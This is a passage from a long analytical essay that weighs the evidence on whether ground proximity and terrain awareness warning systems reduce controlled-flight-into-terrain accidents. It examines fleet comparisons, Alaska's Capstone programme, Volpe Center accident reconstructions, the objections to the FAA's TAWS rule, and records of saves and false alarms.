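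Accidents at small operators also more often involved a pilot who was navigating by sight, flew into cloud or fog, and then hit the ground. This contributed to 24 of the 58 regional and air taxi accidents with enough information to tell, but to only one of 21 at major operators. Comparing equipped with unequipped aircraft across the whole sample therefore partly means comparing airline flying under instrument rules with low-level flying by sight.

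The first airlines to buy a warning system may also be the first to improve training or analyse recorded flight data, in which case a comparison would overstate the device's benefit by including the effects of good management. A comparison can also understate the benefit if an airline equips its aircraft because its routes are dangerous.

Such distortions can be large, as a comparison with known flight counts shows. ICAO's GPWS standard applied to international flights, but major operators had 0.43 CFIT accidents per million scheduled international flights and 0.11 per million domestic ones, a rate 3.8 times higher on the international flights. GPWS is very unlikely to have caused the difference. The domestic figure includes the large American network, where the FAA also required GPWS and radar coverage was good, while many international flights took crews to unfamiliar and less well-equipped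 airports.

### The claim for American turboprops

The 1992 rule that extended GPWS to American turboprops with ten or more seats allowed a better comparison, because similar aircraft had flown with and without the device. AlliedSignal, which made GPWS and EGPWS and later took the name Honeywell, used the records of these aircraft in a comment on the proposal to require TAWS. According to the FAA's final rule of 2000, AlliedSignal estimated that the risk of CFIT had fallen by a factor of 20 to 30 after the 1992 requirement (a risk ratio between 0.03 and 0.05). The FAA's account includes no accident counts, flight counts or dates.

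A reduction that large would have been hard to measure so soon. The Flight Safety Foundation puts CFIT losses among American regional operators at 2.7 a year in 1988–1994. Cutting that rate by a factor of 20 to 30 would leave one accident every seven to 11 years, but AlliedSignal commented only about six years after the rule. At the old rate, there would have been about 16 accidents in that time, so one accident to an equipped aircraft would suggest a 16-fold reduction, two would suggest an eightfold one, and none would be compatible with any large figure. Regional operators do not correspond exactly to the aircraft the rule covered, so this is only a check of scale, but it suggests that the factor of 20 to 30 was very imprecise or was based on other data.

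The FAA's reasoning also fits poorly with the claim. Piedmont Airlines and US Airways asked the agency to exempt turboprops from the TAWS rule because many had only recently received GPWS and nobody had tested how well it worked. The FAA replied that turboprops with GPWS still had a significant number of CFIT accidents in the United States. If GPWS had cut the risk 20- or 30-fold, there should have been very few such accidents.

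Other changes affected the same operators. In December 1995 the FAA brought commuter airlines flying aircraft with ten or more seats under the stricter rules that already applied to large airlines, which changed their training and dispatching. AlliedSignal also had a commercial interest in the outcome, because the proposed rule would require thousands of operators to buy the kind of equipment it made. The experience with turboprops may well show a large benefit from GPWS, but the factor of 20 to 30 does not measure it reliably.

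### Western airlines and the rest of the world

Regional comparisons have the advantage that flight counts are available, at least for major operators. The table gives fatal CFIT accidents per million flights. Khatwa and Roelen calculated the first set of rates from scheduled flights in 1988–1994. They took the second set from Boeing, whose figures are generally higher, probably because they include nonscheduled flights.

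| Region | Khatwa and Roelen | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 0.70 | 2.40 |
| Latin America | 0.63 | 1.14 |
| Asia and Pacific | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| Europe | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| North America | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Middle East | 0.00 | 0.00 |

These gaps opened before EGPWS entered service. By Boeing's figures, the African rate was already about five times the European rate and 80 times the North American rate. Some form of the sixfold gap that Honeywell's chief engineer later described between Western airlines and much of the rest of the world therefore predates EGPWS. Earlier GPWS units, which were also unevenly distributed, could have contributed to it.

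Airports could explain much of the gap. The Flight Safety Foundation cites an earlier study it did with the Dutch laboratory, which found that the risk of an approach or landing accident was about three times higher at airports without approach radar, four times higher where crews could not receive updated weather broadcasts, and five times higher on approaches without an electronic glide path. These factors cannot simply be multiplied, because a poorly equipped airport often lacks all three. But two airlines with identical cockpits could have very different CFIT rates if one flew mainly to such airports.

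Flight International reported that analysts saw a measurable difference in safety between Western airlines that had monitored flight data for many years and those that had not. The magazine also noted that the only two probable CFIT accidents of the year so far had involved twin-turboprop commuter aircraft, which did not have to carry EGPWS. This is consistent with EGPWS being effective, but also with small commuter aircraft being at higher risk for other reasons.

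### What the Capstone programme installed

The Capstone programme came closer to a fair comparison because it set out to equip nearly every commercial aircraft based in one region, instead of leaving the choice to each operator. The FAA and the aviation industry began it in the Yukon-Kuskokwim Delta, a remote area of southwest Alaska. *The Safety Impact of Capstone Phase 1* (Kirkman, 2003) evaluated the programme's first three years for the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit research organization.

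Rural commercial flying in Alaska had an accident rate 2.5 times the American average. In the Delta, passengers and freight arrive at Bethel or one of two smaller hubs and continue to the villages in small single-engined or light twin-engined aircraft. Before Capstone, the pilots of these aircraft had to navigate by sight. They faced fog, icing and flat light, which makes snow-covered ground hard to see even in clear weather. Radar did not reach below about 5,000 feet, and flights often stayed under 2,000 feet. Runways were short and mostly gravel or dirt.

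Each equipped aircraft received a satellite navigation receiver, a data radio and a cockpit screen. The screen showed the aircraft's position on a moving map. It also compared the aircraft's altitude with stored terrain heights, colouring nearby ground yellow if it was close to the aircraft's level and red if it was an immediate hazard. The radio broadcast the aircraft's position once a second so that other equipped aircraft could display it. The first phase did not include the automatic warning that TAWS gives when an aircraft is too low near an airport, so Capstone tested a terrain display and several other aids more than it tested an alarm.

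Many of those aids were on the ground, and some were also available to aircraft without the new equipment.

| Addition | Where and when | Aircraft it could help |
|---|---|---|
| Terrain map | In each aircraft as it was equipped, from 2000 | Equipped aircraft |
| Traffic display | In each aircraft as it was equipped, from 2000 | Equipped aircraft near other equipped aircraft |
| Weather text and radar images in the cockpit | Much of the Delta, but not reliably | Equipped aircraft at sufficient altitude |
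| Automatic weather stations and satellite-guided approaches | Ten airports, all finished by the end of 2002 | Any pilot could hear the weather; only qualified aircraft could fly the approaches |
| Radar-like air traffic control | Bethel from 1 January 2001; Aniak and Saint Mary's from August 2002 | Equipped aircraft |
| Tracking by company managers | 2002 | Equipped aircraft |
| Aircraft positions on a screen in Bethel's control tower | Late 2002, with interruptions | Mainly equipped aircraft |

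Capstone equipped aircraft gradually, at almost six a month in 2000 and 2001, and had reached 140 of the 165 active commercial aircraft based in the Delta by December 2001. By early 2003, equipped aircraft made about 95% of the flights.

Pilots took longer to learn the system. Airlines trained their own pilots, often with videotapes, simulators and instructors from the University of Alaska Anchorage. The university estimated that pilots with little or no training would avoid only 25% of the accidents the avionics could prevent, while those with at least four hours of classroom or simulator teaching and an hour of flight training would avoid 90%. The estimated average for the Delta's commercial pilots was about 50% at the end of 2001 and 67% a year later.

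### Accident rates in the Delta

Kirkman concluded that equipped aircraft had an accident rate 20% to 25% below that of unequipped ones. From 2000 to 2002 the Delta's commercial aircraft had 28 accidents of all kinds, 15 involving equipped aircraft and 13 involving unequipped ones. Equipped aircraft made an average of 65% of the flights, so the formula used above for GPWS gives a risk ratio of 0.62, or a 38% reduction. Kirkman's lower figure comes from a larger comparison group, which includes unequipped flights back to 1993.

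The comparison also depends on the share of flights made by equipped aircraft. Kirkman gives this share as 50% in one passage, apparently by mistake, since the calculation that follows works only with 65%. At 50%, the same accidents would give a risk ratio of 1.15, and equipped aircraft would look slightly more dangerous than unequipped ones.

Chance could also account for the difference. The equipped aircraft had 15 accidents, at a rate 20% to 25% below that of unequipped aircraft. At the unequipped rate, about 19 would be expected. Even if the avionics had no effect, 15 or fewer would occur about one time in five.

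Capstone equipment spread from very few aircraft to nearly all of them in three years, so most unequipped flights took place early and most equipped flights late. By 2002 only one of the nine commercial aircraft in accidents was unequipped. Comparing the two groups is therefore to a large extent another comparison between an earlier and a later period. Ground improvements cause the opposite distortion, because if a new weather station prevented accidents in both groups, its benefit would not appear in the difference between them.

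AVweb's *Capstone Begins To Level The Field In Alaska* gave a much larger figure, reporting that the programme was credited with a "whopping" 40% reduction in crashes over three years. Kirkman's account suggests how such a number could arise. At the end of 2001, equipped aircraft had an accident rate 40% below that of unequipped aircraft, but this was a low point. The running average was based on so few accidents that one more year of data roughly halved the apparent benefit, as regression to the mean would predict.

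Comparing the Delta with the rest of Alaska includes the effect of the ground improvements and allows for changes that affected the whole state. The accident rate in 2000–2002 was 30% lower than before in the Delta and 15% lower elsewhere in Alaska. If the Delta had followed the rest of the state, its rate would have fallen to 85% of the earlier level. It fell to 70%, which is about 18% lower (0.70 / 0.85 ≈ 0.82). The reduction that could be attributed to Capstone is therefore about 18%, less than half the widely quoted 40%.

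The 30% drop in the accident rate depends on how traffic is estimated. The Delta's commercial aircraft had 93 accidents in the ten years from 1990 to 1999 and 28 in the three years from 2000 to 2002, or about 9.3 a year in both periods. The rate could have fallen by 30% only if the number of flights per year rose by about 43%.

Kirkman had no direct record of all these flights, so used the take-offs and landings recorded by Bethel's control tower as a guide. These counts matched the overall trend in passengers, mail and cargo, and rose substantially from the winter of 1999–2000 as mail and cargo volumes grew. If traffic at Bethel grew faster than traffic between the villages, where many of the hazards are, the fall in risk would be smaller than it appears.

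The baseline year also matters, because the Delta's accident rate was substantially higher in the early 1990s than later in the decade. Starting the comparison in 1990 therefore means crediting Capstone with some improvement that came before the program. Kirkman found that the rate for unequipped aircraft had been roughly stable since 1993.

Later results are even harder to interpret. A 2002 federal law changed which Alaskan carriers could receive mail contracts, and therefore how many flights each carrier made. In the same years, carriers began joining the voluntary Medallion programme, which helps operators improve their training and safety management. Nearly all of the Delta's commercial aircraft were flying with Capstone equipment during this period, but either change could also have affected the accident rate or the traffic used to calculate it.

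### Whether the avionics could have prevented enough accidents

Capstone's avionics were meant to prevent three types of accident. In the 1990s, navigation accidents, including CFIT, made up 13% of the Delta's commercial accidents, collisions or near-collisions with other aircraft made up 2%, and accidents caused by poor information, mostly about weather, made up 3%. Most of the rest happened during take-off and landing or followed mechanical failures.

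If Capstone had prevented every accident of all three types, the total would have fallen by 18%. This happens to match the reduction that remains after allowing for the statewide trend, but Capstone would have had to prevent all of these accidents from the first day. Kirkman estimated that, because installation and training were incomplete, the avionics could have prevented only 32% of the relevant navigation accidents and 19% of mid-air collisions in 2000–2002. Together these make up less than 5% of all accidents, and the figure stays below 8% even if every accident caused by poor information is added.

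The avionics' maximum possible benefit is a little higher when only equipped aircraft are counted. Kirkman assumed that the terrain map could prevent 90% of CFIT accidents away from airports if pilots used it fully, and that pilots were on average 54% effective. Equipped aircraft would then avoid about half of their navigation accidents, or 6% of all accidents, and slightly more with collisions included. The observed difference of 20% to 25% is about three times as large, so the avionics' intended functions cannot explain most of it.

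Some of the difference could come from uses that nobody planned. None of the 15 accidents to equipped aircraft involved poor runway conditions, compared with three of the 13 to unequipped aircraft. Observers learned that some pilots heading for a village used the traffic display to see who had landed there before them, then radioed to ask about the runway. This benefit is plausible, but if the three accidents had been distributed at random among the 28, all three would have involved unequipped aircraft about 9% of the time. Kirkman also suggests that companies and pilots may have paid more attention to safety while taking part in the programme. If so, another programme with equally visible support might have achieved something similar.

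The accidents that the terrain map was meant to prevent did not noticeably decline. The Delta had about 12 navigation accidents in the 1990s, or 3.6 every three years, and five from 2000 to 2002, when traffic was heavier. Three of the five involved equipped aircraft, and all three were cases of controlled flight into terrain.

Kirkman attributes the first accident, in 2001, to the pilot's limited training and attitude towards the equipment. In the second, in 2002, the pilot seems to have descended to avoid cloud, lost sight of the ground and turned back before crashing. In the third, the pilot was using the terrain display when the aircraft struck a ridge after a night take-off from Marshall. The village's airstrip had moved a few days earlier, but neither the printed charts nor the stored map showed the new location, and the pilot apparently followed the old departure route. The first-phase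 display was not designed to help during departure. A planned later version could probably have prevented the accident, but only with an updated map.

Capstone may nevertheless have saved that pilot's life, even though the flight counts against it in an accident rate. The pilot was seriously injured and unlikely to survive until morning, but the aircraft had transmitted its position once as it rose above the ridge, and a helicopter crew used that position to find the wreck.

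Counting all accidents may also be the wrong way to judge a programme aimed at the most serious ones. Only eight of the 93 accidents in the 1990s were fatal. Three of those eight involved navigation or other aircraft, compared with about one in seven of all accidents, so Capstone could have prevented a much larger share of fatal accidents than of all accidents. But even without any improvement, the Delta would have had only two or three fatal accidents in the first three years at the 1990s rate, and having none would not have been very surprising.

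Randomly assigning the equipment to half of the aircraft would have removed the differences between operators and between years, but there would still have been too few accidents. Such a trial would need roughly 240 accidents in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a reduction of 20% to 25%. At the Delta's rate of nine accidents a year, that would take about 50 years. Detecting an effect as small as the one expected from the avionics' intended functions would take several centuries.

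## Reconstructions of past accidents with the warning added

When a trial is impractical, analysts can work out whether an alarm would have prevented past accidents. They reconstruct the aircraft's path and the ground beneath it, calculate when each system would have sounded, assume how the crew would have responded, and check whether the aircraft would then have cleared the ground. The crew, weather and airport are the same with and without the alarm, which removes the confounders that affect comparisons between fleets. However, the result depends on the assumed crew response, which nobody observed.

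### A flight path near Eagle, Colorado

Phillips (1999), in *Investigation of Controlled Flight into Terrain*, reconstructed the paths of 13 aircraft that crashed between 1985 and 1997. The FAA wanted to test manufacturers' TAWS designs against these paths. Phillips, who worked at the government's Volpe Center, took altitudes and positions from flight recorders and radar where these existed, and otherwise from sources such as radio conversations. Phillips plotted each aircraft's likely track on a topographical map, read off the height of the ground, and drew straight lines between known altitudes.

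One of the 13 was a Learjet on its way to collect a patient from Eagle on the night of 27 March 1987. It hit a ridge about four nautical miles from the airport, 22 feet below the crest, killing all three people aboard. The table shows the end of its path. Phillips lists no speeds, so the last column assumes 150 knots, a plausible speed for a Learjet on approach.

| Distance from runway (nautical miles) | Ground (feet above sea level) | Aircraft (feet above sea level) | Height above ground (feet) | Seconds to impact |
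|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3 | 7,080 | 8,200 | 1,120 | 96 |
| 7.3 | 7,280 | 8,150 | 870 | 72 |
| 6.3 | 7,200 | 8,100 | 900 | 48 |
| 5.3 | 7,080 | 8,050 | 970 | 24 |
| 4.8 | 7,480 | 8,025 | 545 | 12 |
| 4.5 | 7,800 | 8,010 | 210 | 5 |
| 4.3 | 8,000 | 8,000 | 0 | 0 |

GPWS would have had little basis for an alarm. Between 72 and 24 seconds before impact, the aircraft's height above the ground slowly increased. It then began to fall at more than 2,000 feet a minute, so any terrain-closure alarm would have come in about the last 20 seconds. Phillips describes the aircraft as being in approach configuration. If its wheels and flaps were fully set for landing, that alarm might not have sounded.

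TAWS would have checked the ground ahead. The FAA's equipment standard requires an alert when an aircraft descending on approach is predicted to pass less than 100 feet above the ground, and the Learjet's path led into the ridge. EGPWS, the first system the FAA approved, gives one alert about 60 seconds before a predicted impact and another at about 30 seconds. Sixty seconds before impact, the Learjet was still about 100 feet higher than the crest.

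Whether an alert saves the aircraft depends on how soon and how fast the aircraft climbs. If the alarm sounds *T* seconds before the ridge and the aircraft starts to climb *d* seconds later at *c* feet a second, it gains *c* × (*T* − *d*) feet. The Learjet needed 122 more feet to clear the crest by 100 feet, which takes just under four seconds at 2,000 feet a minute. The pilot could therefore have waited 26 seconds before climbing if the warning came 30 seconds ahead, but only six if it came ten seconds ahead. An analyst who assumes a five-second delay would conclude that a GPWS alarm ten seconds ahead would have prevented this accident, while one who assumes eight seconds would conclude that it would not.

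The calculation also leaves out what the pilot could see. Investigators found that the airport would have been in view until the unlit ridge hid it in the last one to three seconds. A pilot who could see the runway lights might have assumed an alarm was false.

The Learjet carried no flight recorder, so its path is partly guesswork. The altitudes in Phillips's table are probably interpolated, because they lie on an exact straight line for six miles. If the pilot had stayed higher for longer and then descended more steeply, TAWS would have given less warning than these figures suggest.

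### The study of private and corporate flying

The Volpe Center had already completed two larger studies in 1996, which the FAA used to justify the TAWS rule of 2000. One covered 44 accidents between 1985 and 1994 involving private and corporate turbine aircraft with six to ten passenger seats. None of the aircraft had GPWS. According to the FAA's 1998 proposal for the rule, computer modelling showed that GPWS could have prevented 33 of the accidents (75%) and 96 of the 131 deaths, while TAWS could have prevented 42 accidents (95%) and 126 deaths.

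The figure of 42 is for TAWS compared with no warning system. GPWS alone would have prevented three-quarters of the accidents. TAWS would also have prevented nine of the 11 that GPWS would have missed, saving 30 more lives. The FAA noted that Volpe had used the most advanced GPWS for the comparison. The gain would have been larger over the older units that many aircraft still carried.

The manufacturer of EGPWS had chosen its alert times using data from CFIT accidents, possibly including some of these, so the accidents were not an entirely independent test of the system. A system tuned on past accidents should do well when analysts replay them, but may do less well on new ones.

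### The study of airline and commuter accidents

For the other study, Volpe listed 151 accidents from 1985 to 1995 involving aircraft like those the rule would cover, 47 of them in the United States. It lacked the resources to analyse them all, so it picked nine that it considered representative. The FAA concluded from the analysis that EGPWS could probably have prevented all nine.

Even if Volpe had picked the nine accidents at random and judged each one correctly, the true share that EGPWS would have prevented could still be as low as about two-thirds. The case for prevention was also stronger for some accidents than for others. Volpe used 12 to 15 seconds as the GPWS warning time. EGPWS would have added more than 20 seconds to that in seven cases, including two where it would have added more than a minute. In one of the other two, it would have added only a little, and the FAA's case for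 prevention was that a terrain display might have stopped the pilot from turning towards the mountains.

The GPWS already on board should have prevented four of the nine accidents. In two, the unit was disconnected or faulty. In the other two it sounded, but the crew coordinated poorly and acted too late. Volpe still counted all four as preventable by EGPWS, which assumes that the new unit would have been switched on and working and that the same crews would have acted on its warnings. Phillips describes a Boeing 727 whose GPWS was disconnected because Honduran law did not require one. The plane hit a mountain near Tegucigalpa in 1989, killing 131 people. An operator with that policy might have disconnected TAWS too.

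EGPWS gives reason to expect a better outcome, because a crew that wastes 15 seconds arguing can still recover if it has 60. But if none of the four flights had been saved, the count would drop from nine out of nine to five out of nine, or 56%.

Volpe put more weight on the terrain display than on the longer warnings. It argued that crews would have seen the high ground on the screen and steered away before any alarm was needed. This is plausible, but a reconstructed flight path cannot show where pilots would have looked. The FAA did not fully accept the argument. In the final rule, it wrote that "the display itself does not save lives" once an aircraft is in danger, and it made the screen optional for private and small charter aircraft to reduce the cost. If Volpe was right about the display, the rule allowed these operators to buy a less effective system than the one Volpe had studied.

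### Objections to the rule

The FAA received more than 200 comments, and several industry groups attacked the Volpe studies. The business aviation association NBAA reviewed accidents from the same decade and found only six, not 44, that could have been related to CFIT. It attributed most of the accidents to other causes, such as crews deliberately descending below the minimum altitude or flying by sight into cloud. The Regional Airline Association said the common factor was crews' failure to follow procedures. The private pilots' association AOPA said too little was known about the crews' procedures and state of mind to tell whether they would have acted in time. But the airline pilots' union strongly supported the rule.

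The FAA replied that no accident has a single cause. A crew flies a working aircraft into the ground only after something else has gone wrong, so evidence of a mistake does not rule out CFIT. This is a good answer to the regional airlines, because an alarm can rescue a crew whatever error brought it too low. The FAA also pointed out that CFIT was still the leading cause of death in commercial aviation even though airline pilots had the best training in the world, which counts against the argument that better training would prevent these errors.

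The FAA's reply only partly answers NBAA. The FAA's definition of CFIT requires that the crew showed no awareness of the danger, but its listed criteria for selecting the 44 accidents require only that the aircraft was under control, its systems were working and the pilots were not impaired. A separate Volpe Center study of private flying used stricter criteria, excluding crashes around the runway, cases where the pilot knew where the ground was, and possible CFIT accidents with evidence of another cause. Similar criteria would probably have left the FAA with fewer than 44 accidents, but its reply doesn't show how many.

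The Regional Airline Association also objected to Volpe's analysis of six of the nine accidents in which Volpe had found that only TAWS would give a useful warning. Volpe had reasoned that GPWS would not help in these six because the wheels and flaps were set for landing. The association said that its members' crews do not select landing flaps until they can see the airport, so GPWS would still have been active, and it asked Volpe to finish calculating the warning times for the six accidents. The FAA answered that the study's purpose was to test TAWS. This does not address the objection, because if GPWS would have worked for regional crews in all six cases, the gain from TAWS for them would shrink from nine accidents to three.

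The FAA also left AOPA's doubt about crews largely unanswered. It said that the first alert would have given crews time to analyse the situation and that the command to pull up would have let them climb clear. It cited studies in which pilot and aircraft together took an average of 12 to 15 seconds to react, well within the 30 to 60 seconds that EGPWS allows. This shows that a crew that responds normally has enough time, but not how many crews would do so. Crews that have already lost track of their position may be slower than average.

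NBAA's objection matters more than AOPA's for the decision to require TAWS, but AOPA's matters more for judging how well the device works. For private and corporate aircraft, the FAA estimated benefits of $648 million and costs of $164 million. If crews' failings had reduced the share of accidents prevented from 95% to 59%, the benefits would have been about $400 million, still more than twice the cost. If only six of the 44 accidents had been relevant, and these were as deadly and as preventable as the rest, the benefits would have been about $88 million, less than the cost.

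### What pilots expected

The charter operators' association complained that Volpe had not studied its members' accidents, and the FAA had Volpe re-examine the records before issuing the final rule. Two weeks after the rule, Mortimer and von Thaden (2000) published a different kind of estimate for commuter and charter flying in *Estimating the Expected Effectiveness of Enhanced Ground Proximity Warning Systems*. They found 15 CFIT crashes from 1983 to 1998 involving turbine aircraft with six or more passenger seats. They gave 26 experienced pilots brief accounts of the crashes and asked how likely the crew would have been to avoid each one with EGPWS on board. The median answer was 59%.

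The table lists this estimate with the others, including an earlier one by the UK's Civil Aviation Authority for the 11 aircraft in its study that flew into high ground without a working GPWS.

| Source | Accidents | Device | Preventable | Crew response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Aviation Authority | 11, large passenger aircraft | GPWS | 9 (82%) | Assumed correct and timely |
| Volpe Center | 44, private and corporate | GPWS | 33 (75%) | Assumed adequate |
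| Volpe Center | 44, private and corporate | TAWS | 42 (95%) | Assumed adequate |
| Volpe Center | 9, airline and commuter | TAWS | 9 (100%) | Assumed adequate |
| Mortimer and von Thaden | 15, commuter and charter | TAWS | 59% (median rating) | Judged by 26 pilots |

The assumption about how crews respond could account for the whole gap between 95% and 59%. The chance that an alarm prevents an accident is the chance that it sounds in time multiplied by the chance that the crew then responds properly. Volpe's figure for private flying amounts to 0.95 × 1, which means every crew responds properly. If crews do so only 62% of the time, the result is 0.95 × 0.62, or 59%.

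The true figure may still differ from 62%. The two studies covered different kinds of flying, and some of the pilots may have doubted both that the alarm would sound in time and that the crew would obey it. They also worked from short narratives without calculated alert times, and knowing that every flight had crashed may have made them pessimistic. They were giving opinions on a device that had been in service for only a few years. Still, their question covered whether the crew would obey the alarm, which Volpe's modelling largely assumed.

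Accident records partly support the pilots' caution. The Civil Aviation Authority found that two of the three crews whose response to a working GPWS was known had turned or levelled off instead of climbing. Accident records leave out crews who responded well and landed safely, so the missing probability cannot be estimated from them. The authority also thought that probably no warning system would help a crew that deliberately descended to low altitude to find the ground, which is one of the situations NBAA described.

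Realistic response rates could make the advantage of TAWS over GPWS smaller or larger. If crews responded properly to 62% of alarms from either device, GPWS would have prevented about 20 of the 44 private and corporate accidents and TAWS about 26, a gain of six instead of nine. But TAWS gives a longer warning, which is easier to act on. If crews responded properly to half of GPWS alarms and four-fifths of TAWS alarms, GPWS would have prevented about 17 accidents and TAWS about 34, nearly double the gain of nine.

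False alarms also affect how crews respond. The FAA warned that crews will ignore an alarm, or be tempted to disable it, if it sounds too often when nothing is wrong. Reconstructions of crashes show how often an alarm would have sounded when it was needed, but not how many false alarms the same crews would have heard in the months before, because no accident study includes those earlier flights.

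### From preventable accidents to a share of the decline

Even a perfectly accurate preventable share would not measure how much of a later fall in accidents the device caused. The share is calculated from accidents that happened under the old conditions, assuming every aircraft had the device. A real decline also depends on how many aircraft carry it and what else has changed.

Suppose, with invented figures, that there are 100 CFIT accidents in one decade and that TAWS could have prevented 95 of them. In the next decade, there would have been another 100, but better navigation and training prevent 60 before any alarm is needed. Half of the remaining 40 would involve aircraft with TAWS, which prevents 19 of those 20. Accidents fall by 79, and TAWS accounts for 19 of them, or 24%. If TAWS prevented 59% of accidents on equipped aircraft, using Mortimer and von Thaden's figure, instead of 95%,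 its share would be about 16%.

The shares of accidents preventable by different measures can also add up to more than 100%, because several measures could each have prevented the same accident. A study of GPWS and a study of approach clearances could both count Flight 514 as fully preventable.

Accidents can also fall without a warning device. In its study of private flying, the Volpe Center counted 121 CFIT accidents in 1991 and 68 in 1994, a drop of 44%, while accidents from other causes fell by 7%. The FAA did not yet require GPWS or TAWS on these flights. Most of the drop came in the final year, so it may have been partly luck. If a TAWS requirement had taken effect at the start of 1994, a before-and-after comparison would have made the requirement look like an immediate success.

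## Warnings recorded in service, heeded and unheeded

Flights on which the alarm sounded provide direct evidence of how crews respond, which analysts can only assume in reconstructions. Some are potential saves, meaning the warning probably prevented an accident. In others, the aircraft crashed even though the alarm worked. Counting a flight as a save still requires judging what would have happened without the warning.

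### Incident reports from 1976 to 1980

Porter and Loomis looked for saves in the confidential reporting system set up after the loss of Flight 514. Pilots and controllers filed about 23,000 reports between July 1976 and October 1980, and 258 of the hazards and incidents they described involved terrain or obstacles. Some were complaints about unlit towers or unclear charts, and 29 were false alarms. That left 159 actual incidents. Human error contributed to 101 of them, and controllers made about two-thirds of the errors, most often by directing an aircraft below the lowest altitude allowed in that area.

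GPWS or MSAW worked properly in 24 incidents and gave the first warning in 18 of them (GPWS in ten, MSAW in eight). Porter and Loomis judged that six of these flights would otherwise have ended in disaster, three for each system. They considered this count conservative because the reports often didn't make clear how serious the danger had been.

In the most convincing GPWS case, the altimeter showed the 11,000 feet the controller had assigned, but unusual air pressure was making it read 1,400 feet too high. When the alarm sounded, the crew added power and began to climb, but the aircraft's height above the ground still fell to 800 feet before increasing. MSAW would probably not have detected the danger, because the altitude an aircraft's transponder reports also depends on air pressure.

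In one of the MSAW cases, an airliner descended to 600 feet where it should have been at 1,700, apparently because the crew mistook one waypoint for the next. The alarm alerted the radar controller, the tower called the crew, and they climbed. In another incident MSAW gave no alarm, reportedly because maintenance staff had switched it off. A controller noticed the low altitude on the radar display and had the tower warn the crew. Witnesses said the aircraft missed a building by about 100 feet. An alert controller might also have caught some of the flights that MSAW is credited with saving, even without the alarm.

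Six saves in 52 months is about seven in five years. Airline CFIT accidents had fallen by 15 from one five-year period to the next, so the reported saves would account for slightly less than half of the fall, about a quarter for each system. The true share could be higher, because crews did not report every save, or lower, if some of the six flights would have avoided a crash without the alarm.

### Steady near misses and fewer accidents

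The number of CFIT accidents equals the number of times crews unknowingly head for terrain multiplied by the chance that such a flight ends in a collision. Better charts and clearances mainly reduce the first number, while a last-moment warning reduces the second. If near misses held steady while accidents fell, the warnings would deserve more of the credit than better charts and clearances.

The reports seem to fit this pattern. After a peak in early 1978 they levelled off at about 4.5 a month, and Porter and Loomis found no significant trend in the last two years. But the series began in July 1976, after many airlines had installed GPWS and the FAA had changed its rules on approach clearances. If the new rules had halved near misses in 1975, these reports would not show it.

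Reporting was also voluntary, so the totals depend on how willing pilots and controllers were to write in. The alarm can generate reports, because without it a crew that passes just above a ridge in cloud may never know how close it came. Many of the reports did not concern airliners, and of the 83 incidents blamed on controllers, 50 involved private or military aircraft. Even a reliable series going back to 1970 could not separate the effect of GPWS from that of MSAW, since both are last-moment warnings.

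### Later saves and who counts them

Dan Gurney, a safety consultant and former test pilot, analysed six incidents since March 2003 in which TAWS had prevented a potentially fatal accident. According to the trade magazine AIN, all six crews had descended too early on approach and lost track of their position relative to the runway. Two of the aircraft were very low while still 1.5 nautical miles from the runway. In every case the pilots had failed to monitor each other properly.

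All six aircraft had modern electronic displays, which counts against the idea that better displays alone explain the fall in CFIT. But a sample of TAWS warnings would leave out crews whose displays kept them clear of terrain. Gurney chose the six as examples, so they can't be used to estimate how many other saves there were.

Honeywell has far more data, because its EGPWS computers store details of each alert. Bateman (2015) wrote in *Has EGPWS (TAWS) helped lower the flying risk for commercial transport aircraft?* that these records show most pilots recovering after alerts. He added that many pilots hesitate to report such incidents unless someone else has already done so. Honeywell helps airlines investigate them but keeps the results confidential. Honeywell is therefore best placed to count saves, but it also sells the device, and outsiders cannot check its count.

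Bateman listed six incidents from the previous three years that official investigators had described, along with an earlier one in Japan. Some are clearer saves than others, because some crews might have noticed the danger in time without the alarm.

In one of the clearest cases, in October 2010, a controller in Japan directed a Boeing 737 below the minimum altitude and towards mountains near Asahikawa. The aircraft was in cloud, and after two warnings to pull up it passed within 655 feet of a summit. Another good candidate is the approach of an Airbus A320 to Lyon at night in 2012. The aircraft was 950 feet above the ground while still 11 nautical miles from the runway, and the crew could see nothing outside.

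An Airbus A319 approached Tunis too high and too fast in clear weather, and the crew might well have abandoned the landing even without the warning. Near Sumburgh in Scotland, the crew of a Saab 2000 lost control after a lightning strike because they did not realise the autopilot was still on. EGPWS may have saved that aircraft, but the accident would have been a loss of control, so the case does not contribute to the fall in CFIT accidents.

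Most TAWS alerts do not prevent an accident. According to FlightGlobal, the UK Civil Aviation Authority found that British crews could expect about 26 alerts per million flights, with false alarms seven times as frequent as genuine warnings, which implies about three genuine warnings per million flights. Before TAWS, the worldwide rate of fatal CFIT accidents among major operators was 0.24 per million scheduled flights, according to Khatwa and Roelen. If British crews faced the same risk, only about one genuine warning in 14 would have prevented a fatal accident.

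This is a rough estimate. Many of the aircraft behind the earlier accident rate had GPWS, so the rate without any warning device would have been higher, and so would the share of warnings that were saves. But British airlines were probably safer than the world average, which would make the share smaller. Either way, counting every genuine warning as a save would greatly exaggerate the benefit.

### False alarms

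Pilots complained about false alarms from the beginning. Of the 29 reports that Porter and Loomis found, 16 concerned GPWS, 12 MSAW and one both. About half included complaints of distraction and lost confidence in the equipment. One false alarm was so loud that the pilots could not hear each other or the tower. Another distracted the pilots, who let the aircraft slow dangerously just before landing. One pilot thought GPWS more likely to cause an accident than to prevent one. The six probable saves suggest otherwise, but the pilot had probably not heard of them.

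Reports of false alarms fell from 11 in 1978 to three in the first ten months of 1980. The equipment may have improved, or pilots may have stopped reporting them. Some unwanted alarms were not malfunctions. When a controller correctly directed an aircraft low over hills, GPWS could detect the rising ground and sound an alarm even though the aircraft was at a permitted height.

TAWS introduced a new source of error, a stored map that can be wrong or out of date. IATA's *Performance assessment of pilot response to Enhanced Ground Proximity Warning System (EGPWS)* (2019) presents Honeywell's analysis of more than 18 million flights between 1997 and mid-2012, though IATA did not verify the figures. In 44% of the alerts from the map-based functions, the destination runway was missing from the database, often because the airline had not installed the latest version. The computer then treats a normal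 landing as a descent into open country. Only about 2% of these alerts appear to have involved an aircraft that was descending too early or heading for terrain or an obstacle.

Terrain warnings are rare, but most are false, and pilots must still treat each one as real. Honeywell itself estimated, from 500,000 flights in 2005, that there were up to 60 warnings per million departures. At that rate, a pilot who makes 18,000 flights in a career would hear roughly one. At the British rates, only about one such pilot in 17 would hear a genuine warning.

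### Crews that did not respond

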